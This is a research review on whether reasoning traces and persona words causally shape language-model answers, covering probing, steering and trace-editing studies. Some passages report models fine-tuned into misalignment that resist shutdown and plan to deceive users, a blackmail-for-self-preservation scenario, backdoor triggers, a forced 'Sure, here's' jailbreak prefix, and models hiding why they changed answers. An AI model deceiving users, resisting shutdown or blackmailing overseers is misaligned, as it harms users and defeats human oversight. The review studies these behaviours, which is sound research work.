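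A persona can influence an answer even when the model writes no reasoning trace. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) changed only the identity word in the prompt, across 16 identities, and measured the probability of the correct answer as the very next token. The effects could be tiny, and describing the model as a bad student lowered that probability by an average of 0.27 percentage points. A persona could therefore affect the answer before any explanation is written, but the result doesn't suggest that a single word in a prompt usually has much influence.

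### Predicting the answer before the trace

Three studies from March 2026 looked for early answers in activations. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) use the term "pre-committed answer" for an answer the model determines before its trace. They tested five small chat models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families on four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from some premises, whether an action is socially acceptable and whether a sentence about sport is plausible.

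Every prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:". The researchers recorded the activations at the final colon, before any reasoning, and subtracted the average for answers of "no" from the average for answers of "yes". The difference is a direction in the activations, and they tested how well it predicted the model's eventual answers to 500 new questions. They report the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" case scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

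They also took 50 cases the model had answered correctly and replaced the trace with an ellipsis or with an edited version that implied the opposite answer. The results for Gemma 2 9B were as follows.

| Task | Accuracy without and with a trace | AUC before the trace | Answers changed by an ellipsis | Answers changed by a wrong trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 87.4%, 87.8% | 0.999 | 2% | 70% |
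| Social acceptability | 89.8%, 88.6% | 0.996 | 0% | 18% |
| Sport | 77.8%, 89.0% | 0.956 | 52% | 54% |
| Logical deduction | 65.4%, 89.6% | 0.878 | 20% | 38% |

The trace helped most in logical deduction, where it raised accuracy by 24 points and the early probe was weakest. For anachronisms, the trace added almost nothing to accuracy, and removing it almost never changed the answer. Yet a misleading trace changed 70 per cent of those answers, and more than half in each of the other four models. Cox and colleagues describe such answers as "held defeasibly", meaning that the model forms them early but still abandons them when the text supports a different answer.

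The sport questions are harder to explain. A probe could predict the answer very well before the trace, but more than half the correct answers changed when the trace was missing, so a high probe AUC doesn't guarantee that the answer is fixed. Perhaps the activations already contained the relevant facts, such as which sport a player plays, but the model needed the written steps to turn them into an answer.

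Cox and colleagues then added the probe direction to the activations at every token after the prompt. This flipped answers more often than adding a random direction of the same length, and the difference was largest in the bigger models. Some of the resulting traces contained invented facts, which the researchers call confabulation. One model, pushed towards "yes", wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and used this to support the wrong answer. In other traces the stated facts were true but the conclusion didn't follow, which they call non-entailment. For example, a model correctly noted that limes were the cheapest fruit and then rejected the statement that they were.

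The Messi example shows well how text can fit an answer because the same internal steering produced both. It is less clear that the steering acted on an early decision. The researchers kept steering while the model wrote its answer, so part of the effect may have come from pushing the model directly towards "yes" or "no". The steered traces were also often poorly reasoned. The judge found both false premises and an unsupported conclusion in 108 of a random sample of 200, which the researchers used to check the judge's consistency.

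Cox and colleagues think the direction represents general concepts, such as implausibility, that determine the answer to a particular question, so it need not mean "my answer is yes".

### Early decisions in reasoning models

The persona mentions in o3-mini came from a reasoning model, so it matters whether these results also hold for reasoning models. When Cox and colleagues repeated their experiment on GPT-OSS 20B, which is a reasoning model, the early probe had an AUC above 0.9 only for anachronisms, and steering changed hardly any more answers than a random push did. They suggest that reinforcement learning makes a model depend more on its reasoning trace.

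*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, April 2026) found much stronger effects in two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. The models had to choose between calling a software tool and answering without one. Before the first token of reasoning, a probe could predict the choice with an AUC above 0.9 on both benchmarks. The probe's accuracy dropped early in the trace and recovered by the end. Steering at the strongest settings flipped between 11 and 79 per cent of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and whether the steering pushed toward or away from calling the tool. Steering along an unrelated direction flipped none.

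In one example, a user asked Qwen to play "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play the song. With steering, it considered the same mismatch in its trace, but concluded that the user might want the volume tool and set the volume to 100. Two judges agreed on how to classify 58 cases in which steering made Qwen call a tool on that benchmark, and they classified 53 of them as invented support.

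These results don't necessarily conflict with the one for GPT-OSS. Esakkiraja and colleagues left GPT-OSS out of their steering experiments because its architecture requires a different technique, so the failure to steer it may be due more to the method than to how reasoning models work. The tasks also differ. The prompt often makes it obvious whether a suitable tool exists, so the model has less to work out in its trace.

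Steering also flipped Qwen's decisions more often with reasoning on than with it off (62 against 29 per cent for added tool calls on one benchmark). This suggests that the trace influences the decision, but the steering acted on every token, so a longer text also gave it more chances to take effect.

The same kind of decision can form early or late, depending on whether the model reasons before answering. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied a model's decision whether to intervene. With reasoning off, a probe predicted the decision from the prompt with an AUC of 0.997. With reasoning on, the probe was, for most of the trace, little better than a prediction from the text alone, and its AUC reached 0.976 only at the end.

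### Detecting the influence of a hint

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, combined the hint tests described earlier with probes. They gave Qwen3-8B (with reasoning on), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, algebra, science and common sense. Each model answered every question without a hint and then with a hint for each possible option. The hint was an expert's opinion, an answer attributed to the model itself or a tag in the question's metadata.

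They labelled a response "motivated" if the model switched to the hinted option, "aligned" if it would have chosen that option anyway, and "resistant" if it kept a different answer. For the expert and metadata hints, they left out traces that used words such as "hint" or "expert". They then trained probes on activations from before and after the trace. These probes were more flexible than the linear ones described so far.

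Probes applied before the trace separated motivated responses from all others with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.82. They distinguished motivated responses from aligned ones about as well as GPT-5-nano, which had read the whole trace. Probes applied at the end of the trace did better than GPT-5-nano, by a wide margin for Qwen and Gemma and a smaller one for Llama.

The researchers also tested whether a probe could recover which option the hint had favoured. For Qwen on one set of questions, accuracy was 99 per cent at the start of the trace, close to guessing in the middle and 95 per cent near the end. The hint seems to matter again when the model is about to answer. However, the probes could recover the hint even when the model had rejected it, so their accuracy doesn't show that the hint determined the answer.

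The early AUC is well above chance but too low to suggest that the outcome was always settled. The probe may also be detecting uncertainty rather than a decision, since models are easiest to sway on questions they are unsure about. A persona, such as a deferential character that tends to go along with experts, could produce the same pattern. Mirtaheri and Belkin didn't intervene on the activations, and they leave open what their probes detect and whether it causes anything.

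They didn't alter the traces either, so they have only indirect evidence that the reasoning in the traces helped produce the answers. The models resisted hints most often on algebra problems, where they could calculate an answer, and followed them more often on common-sense questions. Calculating in the trace may have helped the models resist hints on algebra, but they may also have been more certain of their first guess.

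### Easy questions and hard questions

The third March study, *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026), used much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters and GPT-OSS 120B. It compared three ways of predicting the final answer partway through a trace. The first used a probe that combined activations from all the tokens so far. The second cut the trace short and made the model answer immediately. In the third, Gemini 2.5 Flash read the partial trace and judged which answer the model was heading for.

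They call reasoning "performative" when the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out. To measure this, they compared how quickly the probe and the reader gained accuracy over the course of the trace. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU, a broad exam with many simple recall questions, and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions. On these harder questions, the probe and the reader improved together, which is what we would expect if the trace was helping to produce the answer. The contrast was smaller for GPT-OSS, with a difference of 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond.

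On a question about the term "New World Order", the probe predicted an answer with more than 90 per cent confidence from the first step. DeepSeek-R1 nevertheless wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. On a question about Python, by contrast, the probe predicted the answer for Python 2 until the trace reached a difference in Python 3, when both the text and the probe's prediction changed.

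Some of the gap on easy questions comes from how the probe and the reader were compared. The probe can use the question before the trace begins, while the researchers told the reader to give no prediction unless the text showed a clear leaning. A careful person who lists the options before naming a favourite would look performative on this measure. But making the model answer early gave much the same pattern as the probe, so the answers were available early.

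The most relevant result for persona words is that DeepSeek-R1 changed course with phrases such as "wait" and "aha" less often when the probe was confident throughout. In its traces on MMLU, these changes occurred in 2.0 per cent of steps when the probe was confident throughout and 4.5 per cent otherwise. This is evidence against the view of Kambhampati and colleagues that an "aha" reflects no change inside the model. However, the link held only for whole responses. Boppana and colleagues found no consistent pattern in whether the phrase or the shift in confidence came first, and they didn't steer the models to find out.

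Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, located the point where the trace stops affecting the answer. They cut traces off after each sentence and made the model answer. Confidence in the final answer usually jumped at a single sentence, which they call the commitment boundary. On average, Google's Gemma 4 reached it after 13 to 23 per cent of the trace and GPT-OSS 20B after 43 to 68 per cent, depending on the task.

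To test the boundary, the researchers altered a fifth of the numbers in GPT-OSS's traces on competition mathematics. The answer stayed the same in 95 per cent of runs when the altered numbers came after the boundary, but in only 61 per cent when they came before it. The researchers excluded cases where the model could already answer correctly without a trace, so these figures apply to traces that had helped.

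A persona line written before the decision might help determine the answer, while one written afterward probably has little effect, although it could still reflect the persona that produced the decision. The o3-mini study labelled whole traces, so its counts don't show where in a trace the persona mentions appeared.

### When a readable answer isn't a decision

A probe applied partway through a reasoning trace may detect the word the model is about to write instead of its final answer. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this with puzzles that have several candidate answers. They recorded activations just before Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong candidate in its written reasoning, and trained one probe to predict that candidate and another to predict the final answer. The first probe was right 96.6 per cent of the time. The second managed only 22.1 per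 cent, against 18.6 per cent for guessing, even though the model went on to answer correctly in every case they analysed.

This objection barely applies to Cox and colleagues, whose probe read the activations before the trace began, when the model was not about to write a candidate answer. It could apply to *Reasoning Theater*, but Han and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B with reasoning on, using MMLU questions and a probe that covered the whole trace so far. In that test, the final answer was much easier to predict than the next candidate. The objection still matters for persona words, because a "bad boy" direction that is active just before the model writes "bad boy" may only be helping to write the phrase.

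Even a real early leaning can be temporary. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs. Jo looked for an early leaning using a second model trained to answer questions about activations. Just before the recommendation, this second model detected "walk" in 10 of 16 runs that ended in walking and in 5 of 6 that ended in driving. On unrelated text, it answered "walk" only 17 per cent of the time. The result is preliminary, with only six driving runs, but it is consistent with the model leaning towards walking by default and further reasoning occasionally overriding that.

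### Training the answers but not the traces

All these experiments concern answers to particular questions, whereas emergent misalignment involves a broad change in behaviour. The most informative study of traces in emergent misalignment is *Thought Crime*, which Chua, Betley and colleagues published in June 2025. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, which can answer with or without a trace, on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. They turned reasoning off during fine-tuning and on for the tests.

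The model became broadly misaligned. It resisted being shut down in 10 per cent of tests, compared with none before fine-tuning, and it gave more false answers to questions about common misconceptions. A version trained on correct medical advice was much less misaligned.

The traces before the bad answers contained either open plans to deceive, such as "I'll trick the user", or harmless-sounding justifications, such as the claim that taking five sleeping pills at once is safe. When the model resisted shutdown, GPT-4.1 flagged the trace as suspicious 76 per cent of the time. On questions about sleeping pills, 87 per cent of the traces contained false but innocent-looking reasoning, which GPT-4.1 tended to miss. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* describes a similar pair of traces, one containing a plan for a cover story and another presenting the concealment as offering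 "a different perspective".

The training examples contained no reasoning text, so the wording of the traces can't have spread by being rewarded along with the answers, as it could have in o3-mini. The content of the traces had to come from the model's earlier training, including the human writing it had learned from, or from an indirect effect of learning to give bad answers. Chua and colleagues suspect that the false justifications arose indirectly, because training on misleading answers also taught the model to reason misleadingly. The open plans are harder to explain this way, since advice meant to look harmless doesn't contain a stated intention to deceive.

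The model still had the correct information when it made the false claims. When the researchers replaced the usual user and assistant markers with a template for an honest character, it again identified five sleeping pills as dangerous.

They also trained models to misbehave only when the prompt contained a trigger, such as "Country: Singapore". The trigger often appeared in the traces as a reason for the bad choice, although nothing in training had taught the model to mention it. To test whether the model would mention any unusual detail, the researchers added a distractor, the year 2026. The model mostly mentioned Singapore, and another version trained with the trigger and distractor swapped mostly mentioned 2026. This is some of the best evidence that a real cause of a model's behavior can appear in its trace even when the model wasn't trained to report it. But the model can copy a trigger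 from the prompt, while a persona state gives it no such phrase to copy.

### How each reading explains both kinds of trace

On the mediation reading, fine-tuning on bad advice makes a deceptive character more probable, and that character writes both kinds of trace, much as a con artist might privately plan a fraud or rehearse the story meant for the victim. The sleeping-pill test fits this reading well, because the false claims disappeared when the speaker changed. But they would also have disappeared if the model had learned a habit of giving bad advice that depended on the usual assistant markers. A deceiver could write almost anything, so the reading doesn't predict when each kind of trace will appear.

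The narration reading better explains why the kind of trace depends on the question. On this reading, training has made bad answers more likely by some means other than a character, and the model writes the lead-up that such an answer would have in human text. Stories about machines facing shutdown often involve scheming, while advice about pills usually sounds reassuring. The reading still needs a cause that isn't a character but is broad enough to affect answers about both medicine and shutdown. A general preference for the worse option might be enough.

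On the self-conditioning reading, fine-tuning changes how the trace begins, and the trace then leads to the answer. A plan to trick the user makes a lie more probable, and a false statement about a normal dose makes dangerous advice a sensible conclusion. The study by Cox and colleagues shows that misleading traces can overturn even an answer the model formed early. But Chua and colleagues trained the model to give bad answers with no trace, so the trace can't be the original source of the harm. It could still make a bad answer more likely or less likely.

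## When persona words change what comes next

A trace can affect an answer because the network's earlier output becomes part of its input, and a token that had a one-in-fifty chance of being chosen counts as input just as much as one that was nearly certain. If a trace includes the words "as the bad boy here", the network continues a text whose speaker has just called himself a bad boy, and in human writing such speakers tend to stay in character.

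Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat this as an update of the odds on a persona. If $c$ is the persona, $c'$ is everything else and $x$ is the text so far, then

$$\log\frac{P(c \mid x)}{P(c' \mid x)} = \log\frac{P(c)}{P(c')} + \log\frac{P(x \mid c)}{P(x \mid c')}$$

The first term on the right is the model's starting lean towards the persona, and the second is the evidence in the text. In a made-up example, the odds on a reckless persona start at 1 to 99, and each reckless sentence is three times as likely from that persona as from the usual Assistant. One such sentence raises the probability of the persona from 1 per cent to 3, four raise it to 45, and six raise it to 88, so most of the rise comes after the first two sentences.

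The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 earlier exchanges in which the assistant answered yes-or-no questions as, say, a narcissist or a psychopath would. The probability of another answer in character followed the same shape, rising slowly, then steeply, then levelling off. Steering towards the persona shifted the whole curve, as a change in the first term should. However, evidence built up more slowly than the number of examples. The examples also all supported the same persona, whereas a trace may have one persona line among many lines of ordinary working. One line probably can't override a strong default, but it could change the behaviour of a model that training on bad advice has already brought close to the steep part of the curve.

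Chance mentions also wouldn't make bad answers more common overall if a network predicted perfectly and sampled from its own predictions. The average of $P(c \mid x)$ over all the traces it might write would equal $P(c)$, so traces that happened to raise the probability of a persona would balance traces that happened to lower it. Chance mentions would affect only which answers were bad. The self-conditioning reading can therefore explain a higher overall rate only if training made persona words more frequent or made the network react to them more strongly. Either could have happened in o3-mini, because reinforcement learning rewarded its traces along with its answers.

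### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The term "self-conditioning" comes from a study of arithmetic, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave models a list of five-letter words with a number for each, and had them keep a running total of the numbers as new words came in. Accuracy fell as the task went on. To find out why, they rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, and larger models were no less affected.

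Models that reason before answering largely did not show this effect, which weakens the analogy with reasoning traces. These models can work out each new step afresh, so their past answers may matter less. But a persona line is part of the reasoning itself, so it may still influence the steps that follow.

Reasoning doesn't always help, either. *Contextual Drag* (2026) describes models that received a wrong draft solution to a puzzle such as Game of 24, where the aim is to make 24 from four numbers. When a model correctly judged the draft to be wrong, the draft generally still influenced the structure of its new attempt. In these runs, GPT-OSS-20B remained much less accurate than without a draft, while some of the Nemotron models partly recovered or even did better. The o3-mini counts could include traces that mention DAN only to reject the idea, and the rejected persona could still affect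 the answer in those traces.

*Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that when seven open-weight models answered hard science questions wrongly, more than 75 per cent of their wrong answers repeated a mistake already in the conversation. The models also became more confident after seeing earlier answers, even wrong ones. The 75 per cent should be compared with chance, because each question has only three wrong options. If the conversation already contained two of them, a random wrong answer would be a repeat two times in three. These results show that a model's context can mislead it. They don't show that a persona would spread in the same way, because copying an answer is simpler than taking on a character.

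### Measuring after the words

If a persona direction is strongly active two sentences after the words "bad boy persona", we can't tell from that activity alone which of three explanations is right. The persona state may have come first and produced the words, the words may have created the state, or the network may only be representing a phrase it has just read.

Measuring a persona direction at the user's question is more informative than measuring it just before the persona line. If the direction is already unusually active at the question, reading the line can't have caused that activity. Just before the line, the direction may be active only because it helps produce the next word. Researchers could also estimate the effect of reading the line by pasting it into an ordinary model's trace and measuring how much the direction's activity rises.

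*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that separates the presence of a word from any intention to say it. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.1 which word came to mind when it read a sentence, but filled in a random word as its reply. When they asked whether it had meant to say that word, the model usually called it an accident. When they also added a direction for the random word to the activations at the original sentence, before the word appeared, the model called it an accident less often and sometimes invented a reason for having chosen it. Adding the direction after the word had no similar effect.

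The text was the same in every case, so the earlier internal state changed the model's verdict. A similar test could add a persona direction before or after a persona line and check whether the model goes on to treat the line as its own. But the model's account of which persona was active would be weak evidence. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that large open models can detect that someone has altered their activations but can't reliably identify the added concept. When they guess, they tend to name common, concrete things.

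### The paperclip example

A few words in a reasoning trace can determine much of what follows. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants and started its trace with "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of". Almost any natural ending to that sentence names a goal. The model completed the sentence with a goal about paperclips, then gave a harmless answer to the question.

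According to the essay, the opening brought in a character from writing about AI. It describes a similar effect in attacks that force a reply to begin with "Sure, here's". After those words, the most likely Assistant is one that is complying, so the network continues the reply that way.

The example also fits the narration reading, in which no character with that goal ever takes over. The network finishes the sentence as an author would, and the ordinary Assistant then answers the question. Elsewhere in the essay, Marks and colleagues consider a related possibility, that the network simulates a whole story in which the Assistant is only one character. A turn in the plot would then reflect the psychology of an implied author rather than the Assistant's.

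The harmless answer doesn't help decide between these explanations, because an AI would probably give one whether or not it was hiding a goal. The AI begins by saying that it can't speak to all the technical differences between assistants, which could be evasion or ordinary modesty.

A better test would give the model a choice that affects paperclips. For example, it could recommend one of two suppliers to a small business, where one supplier is worse for the customer but would make more paperclips. Researchers could run the test with and without the planted opening. If the model already had the goal, it should favour the paperclip supplier with or without the opening. If the opening created a character with that goal, the model should favour that supplier only after the opening. If the paperclips were only narration, the opening should not make the model favour that supplier.

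Changing the prompt's wording would also help. If the model changed its secret goal to buried treasure when the prompt described it as a pirate's parrot, the goal would clearly depend on the genre. But naming paperclips every time wouldn't show that the model had that goal, because paperclips are the stock answer. Researchers would also need to know how often the model writes "paperclips" after a third-person opening about a robot with a secret.

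They could also check whether the model represents its confession as true. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) did this for historical characters in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They had Llama 3.3 70B play figures such as Darwin and used probes to score false statements that the character would have believed, such as that light travels through an invisible aether. The scale ran from 0 for a typical false statement to 1 for a typical true one. Fine-tuning on answers in character made the model identify itself as the character 98 per cent of the time, but raised the scores of these falsehoods by only 0.05. Training that caused emergent misalignment raised the scores of falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28. When challenged, the misaligned model maintained false claims 56 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for the model fine-tuned to play a character.

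If a probe scored "my goal is to make paperclips" as false just after the model wrote it, that would be evidence that the model was narrating a character. A score of true would be harder to interpret. *Where is the Mind?* cites work by Lampinen and colleagues in which the direction for truth depended on the persona, so such a score might mean only that the statement was true of the character.

Someone else wrote the opening of the paperclip text, so what Claude Opus 4 wrote next may differ from what it writes after a persona line of its own. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) found that chat models are much more certain about the next token when they continue their own text than when they continue another model's. When a chat model is asked to think of a food, its choice is usually settled before its first token, and an imposed opening about haggis makes it less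 certain about what follows. They conclude that a model's behaviour after an imposed opening is not the same as its natural behaviour.

### Planting reasons in a trace

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* describes the largest experiment of this kind. Hao, Chen and colleagues gave three reasoning models 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. For each request, there was one item that the models almost always included, such as Einstein for the list of scientists. The researchers then planted a hint in the trace, a sentence telling the model to leave that item out. An "extreme" hint gave hatred of humans as the reason, while a "plausible" one might say that pseudoscientists had misused Einstein's name. Afterwards, they asked the model why the item was missing. The models wrote 45,000 lists in total, 30,000 of them with a hint.

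| Model | Item listed, no hint | Item listed, extreme hint | Item listed, plausible hint | Admitted extreme hint | Admitted plausible hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

Words in a trace can clearly change an answer. But every hint contained an order to leave something out, so the model could have followed the order without taking on the attitude. The Qwen models seem to have done this, because a hint that gave a mild reason worked about as well as one that expressed hatred of humans. DeepSeek-R1 did respond more to the extreme hint, but that hint was also worded more forcefully. These results are good evidence for the direct path from words to behaviour, but not much evidence either way about the path through a persona. To test that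 path, the researchers could plant "I hate humans" without an order and see whether the model became more hostile on unrelated questions.

In a small case study, a model attributed the omission to the user when the hint was in the user's message, but wrote as if the decision were its own when the hint was in the trace. A persona line in a trace may therefore have a different effect from the same words in a prompt.

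The low admission rates suggest that asking a model whether a persona influenced its answer would be unreliable. The true rates may be somewhat higher, because the researchers appear to have asked about all 30,000 lists, including those that still contained the item.

The researchers also measured trait directions in Qwen3-8B while it explained the missing item. The activations aligned most closely with the sycophancy direction, with a maximum correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.44 for evil and 0.41 for dishonesty. They interpret this as a sign of a systematic pattern behind the false explanations. But they averaged the activations over the explanation, so the correlations could reflect its accommodating tone. They also measured at the last token before the explanation, but by then the model had already processed the hint and its own list. Comparing false explanations with honest ones would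 help, and Qwen3-8B gave enough honest ones after plausible hints for this comparison.

Planted sentences don't always have such large effects. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) used a scenario in which a model can blackmail someone to protect itself. Inserting handwritten sentences of doubt or ethical concern into the trace barely changed how often the model chose blackmail. The researchers then had the model rewrite the same point in the trace many times and kept versions that expressed the same concerns in its own words. These had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail completely. The planted sentence in the list experiment gave an order that little else conflicted with, whereas those in the blackmail experiment went against a plan already under way, and the model often ignored them or soon returned to the plan.

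The blackmail traces also contain the closest thing to a persona line that anyone has tested this way. Some include statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". Macar and colleagues removed these statements, regenerated the rest of the trace, and repeated this until nothing similar came back. The rate of blackmail hardly changed, whereas removing sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect. They conclude that the statements about survival are mostly rationalization. The result is strong evidence that the statements didn't cause the blackmail, but weaker evidence against a self-preserving persona, because such a persona would still be there after the statements were removed.

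How readily a sentence returns also helps show why the model wrote it. *Thought Anchors* (2025) notes that the preceding text can constrain some steps so strongly that the model writes much the same thing each time. The statements about survival disappeared after only one to four attempts. A "bad boy" line that disappeared as easily was probably a chance choice of words, but if it kept returning, something in the prompt or the trained network must have been making it likely. That could be a storytelling habit or a persona.

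### Changing the text and changing the activations

All these experiments change the text, so they can't show which internal state carries the effect. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) compared text editing with activation patching on the same questions. Each question relied on a chain of invented facts, such as "the owner of Mirv is Tolb" and "the neighbour of Tolb is Sen". When asked for the neighbour of Mirv's owner, the model writes "Tolb" as its first step and "Sen" as its answer.

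In the editing test, the researchers changed "Tolb" in the trace to another name, such as "Rask", whose neighbour is Pell, and let the model continue. In the patching test, they left "Tolb" in the text but replaced its activations at one layer with those from a run in which the model had written "Rask". In both tests, the step counted as a cause only if the answer changed to "Pell", so a patch that merely disrupted the model didn't count.

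In Qwen3-4B, 88.2 per cent of steps passed the editing test. On the same items, the patching score was 11.4 points lower, at about 77 per cent. Patching random positions produced the target answer about 11 per cent of the time. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B scored 67.6 per cent by editing and 54.8 per cent by patching. Its patching score fell from 68 per cent on two-step chains to 30 per cent on six-step chains, while the larger model's stayed between 75 and 79 per cent.

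The methods differ because an edit changes the word itself, so every layer processes "Rask" and every later token can refer back to it. A patch changes one layer at the word's position, while the layers below still process "Tolb" and can pass it on. After an edit, the model can also reread the trace and follow the new text, even if it would otherwise have reached the answer by another route. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane therefore treat editing scores as an upper limit on how much the model relied on its steps.

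Patching may also miss real effects. When the researchers patched the original fact in the prompt and let the model write a new trace, the answer changed as predicted only 83 per cent of the time. Such misses could account for part of the 11-point gap, so the true figure may lie between the two scores.

A persona line differs from these steps because the answer doesn't need any information from it. Editing the line would measure the full effect of its words, including any persona state they create. Patching would change only the state at that position and measure its effect while the words stay the same. If editing had a large effect and patching had almost none, the model would probably be responding to the wording, unless the researchers had patched the wrong layer.

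### Personas in prompts and personas by steering

Researchers have used patching to trace a persona word's effect through a network, but only for words in a prompt. In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, Poonia and Jain chose exam questions that Llama 3.2 1B answered correctly with one identity word in the prompt and incorrectly with another. They copied activations from the correct run into the incorrect one and measured how much the correct option's score rose.

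The largest effects came from the early feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, and the middle attention layers, which carry information between positions. Patching the first feed-forward layer at the persona word alone worked nearly as well as patching it at every position. The authors conclude that the early layers turn the word into a richer representation, which the middle layers then use to influence the answer.

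The self-conditioning reading requires this kind of route, from a word to an internal representation to the answer. But the first step is almost guaranteed, because the prompts differ in only one word, and replacing that word's activations in the network's early layers is nearly the same as replacing the word. The experiment also doesn't show that the representation is a persona, since the idea of "bad" could lower a score without involving a character. The models were also small. Someone could run the same test on a reasoning trace by replacing "bad boy" with "careful".

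Steering is not a reliable substitute for such a test. In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models the same personalities by describing them in prompts and by steering, and found that the personalities' safety rankings could differ between the two methods. In one Llama model, a conscientious and agreeable persona was among the safest when described in a prompt and the most dangerous when produced by steering. Other models showed different patterns. The two methods also produced quite different internal states in the network, whereas two ways of describing a persona in a prompt produced similar ones.

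This seems to conflict with Bigelow and colleagues' finding that text and steering add up as if they acted on the same belief, but they measured only whether the model gave the answers that defined the persona. Li and colleagues measured whether it complied with harmful requests, which a steering direction can affect for reasons unrelated to the character. In the Llama model, the conscientiousness direction partly opposed the refusal direction, so steering toward conscientiousness may have weakened refusals directly. Steering a model with an "evil" direction may therefore reveal little about what the words "bad boy persona" would do in the same model's trace.

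## Traces that read like several people talking

The o3-mini traces that mentioned a persona gave it a name. Other traces name nobody but read as if several people were working on a problem together, with one proposing a step, another objecting and a third settling the matter. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* that this exchange helps explain why reasoning models do well on hard problems. They call it a "society of thought", meaning text that simulates a conversation among perspectives with different personalities and expertise. If those perspectives existed inside the network and not only in the text, persona structure would be a normal part of reasoning, not just a side effect of bad training.

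In this study, however, a second language model named the characters. DeepSeek-R1 wrote remarks such as "Wait, that's not a word", and the second model decided which speaker they came from and gave that speaker a title. o3-mini, by contrast, wrote "bad boy persona" itself. DeepSeek-R1's remarks can still count as persona vocabulary, which includes voicing a role without naming it, but an outside reader has to decide that they voice a role.

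### Counting the voices

Kim and colleagues had six models write out their working on 8,262 problems from six standard benchmarks covering logic, mathematics, science and following instructions. Two of the models were reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. The other four were ordinary chat models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-2.5-32B, which came from the same pre-trained networks as the two reasoning models.

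Gemini 2.5 Pro counted four "conversational behaviours" in the traces: asking a question and answering it, shifting perspective, conflict between perspectives, and reconciling them. After adjustment for the problem and trace length, the share of traces with repeated questions and answers was 34.5 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-R1 than for DeepSeek-V3. The gap was 21.3 points for shifts of perspective and 19.1 for reconciliation. For QwQ, the shares were 29 to 46 points higher than for its chat-model counterpart across all four behaviours. The chat models seldom showed any of them, whether they had 8 billion parameters or 671 billion, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

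The definitions of these behaviours are broad. A shift of perspective includes any move to a different idea, assumption or approach, and "Wait, that can't be right" counts as conflict. A single speaker could show all of these behaviours, and someone doing a crossword alone would show these two within a few minutes. The counts are still good evidence that reasoning models question and correct themselves more than chat models do.

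The judge's second task was to estimate how many perspectives each trace contained, fill in a ten-item personality questionnaire for each perspective, describe its expertise and assign every part of the text to one of them. It found about three perspectives in a typical reasoning-model trace and between one and two in a typical chat-model trace. In one of DeepSeek-R1's chemistry traces it found five, including a "Planner/Executor", an "Associative Expert" who recalled similar reactions, and a "Critical Verifier". It found seven when DeepSeek-R1 rewrote a sentence about flinging hatred into a fire. One of them objected that a draft had added "deep-seated", which wasn't in the original.

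The perspectives within a DeepSeek-R1 trace varied more than those within a DeepSeek-V3 trace, most clearly in neuroticism and agreeableness. They varied less in conscientiousness, because nearly all of them seemed hard-working. Kim and colleagues point out that human teams also tend to do better when their members vary in extraversion and neuroticism but are similarly conscientious.

A simpler explanation is that the questionnaire measured which part of the task the model was doing. In the chemistry trace, the perspective that struggled to picture a complicated molecule had the highest possible neuroticism score, and the Critical Verifier had the lowest possible agreeableness score. A person sounds anxious when stuck and disagreeable when looking for mistakes, so one person alternating between the two would produce much the same spread of scores.

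### A test on human debates

To check the judge, the researchers used 1,196 transcripts of Intelligence Squared public debates, each with two to eight participants. They removed the speakers' names and joined the text into a single block to resemble a reasoning trace. The judge's estimates of the number of speakers correlated with the true numbers at 0.86. It assigned 82 per cent of the words to the right person with two speakers, 76 per cent with three and 69 per cent with four. Its estimates of how much the speakers' expertise varied correlated at 0.55 with estimates based on their real biographies. The researchers report no comparable check on the personality scores.

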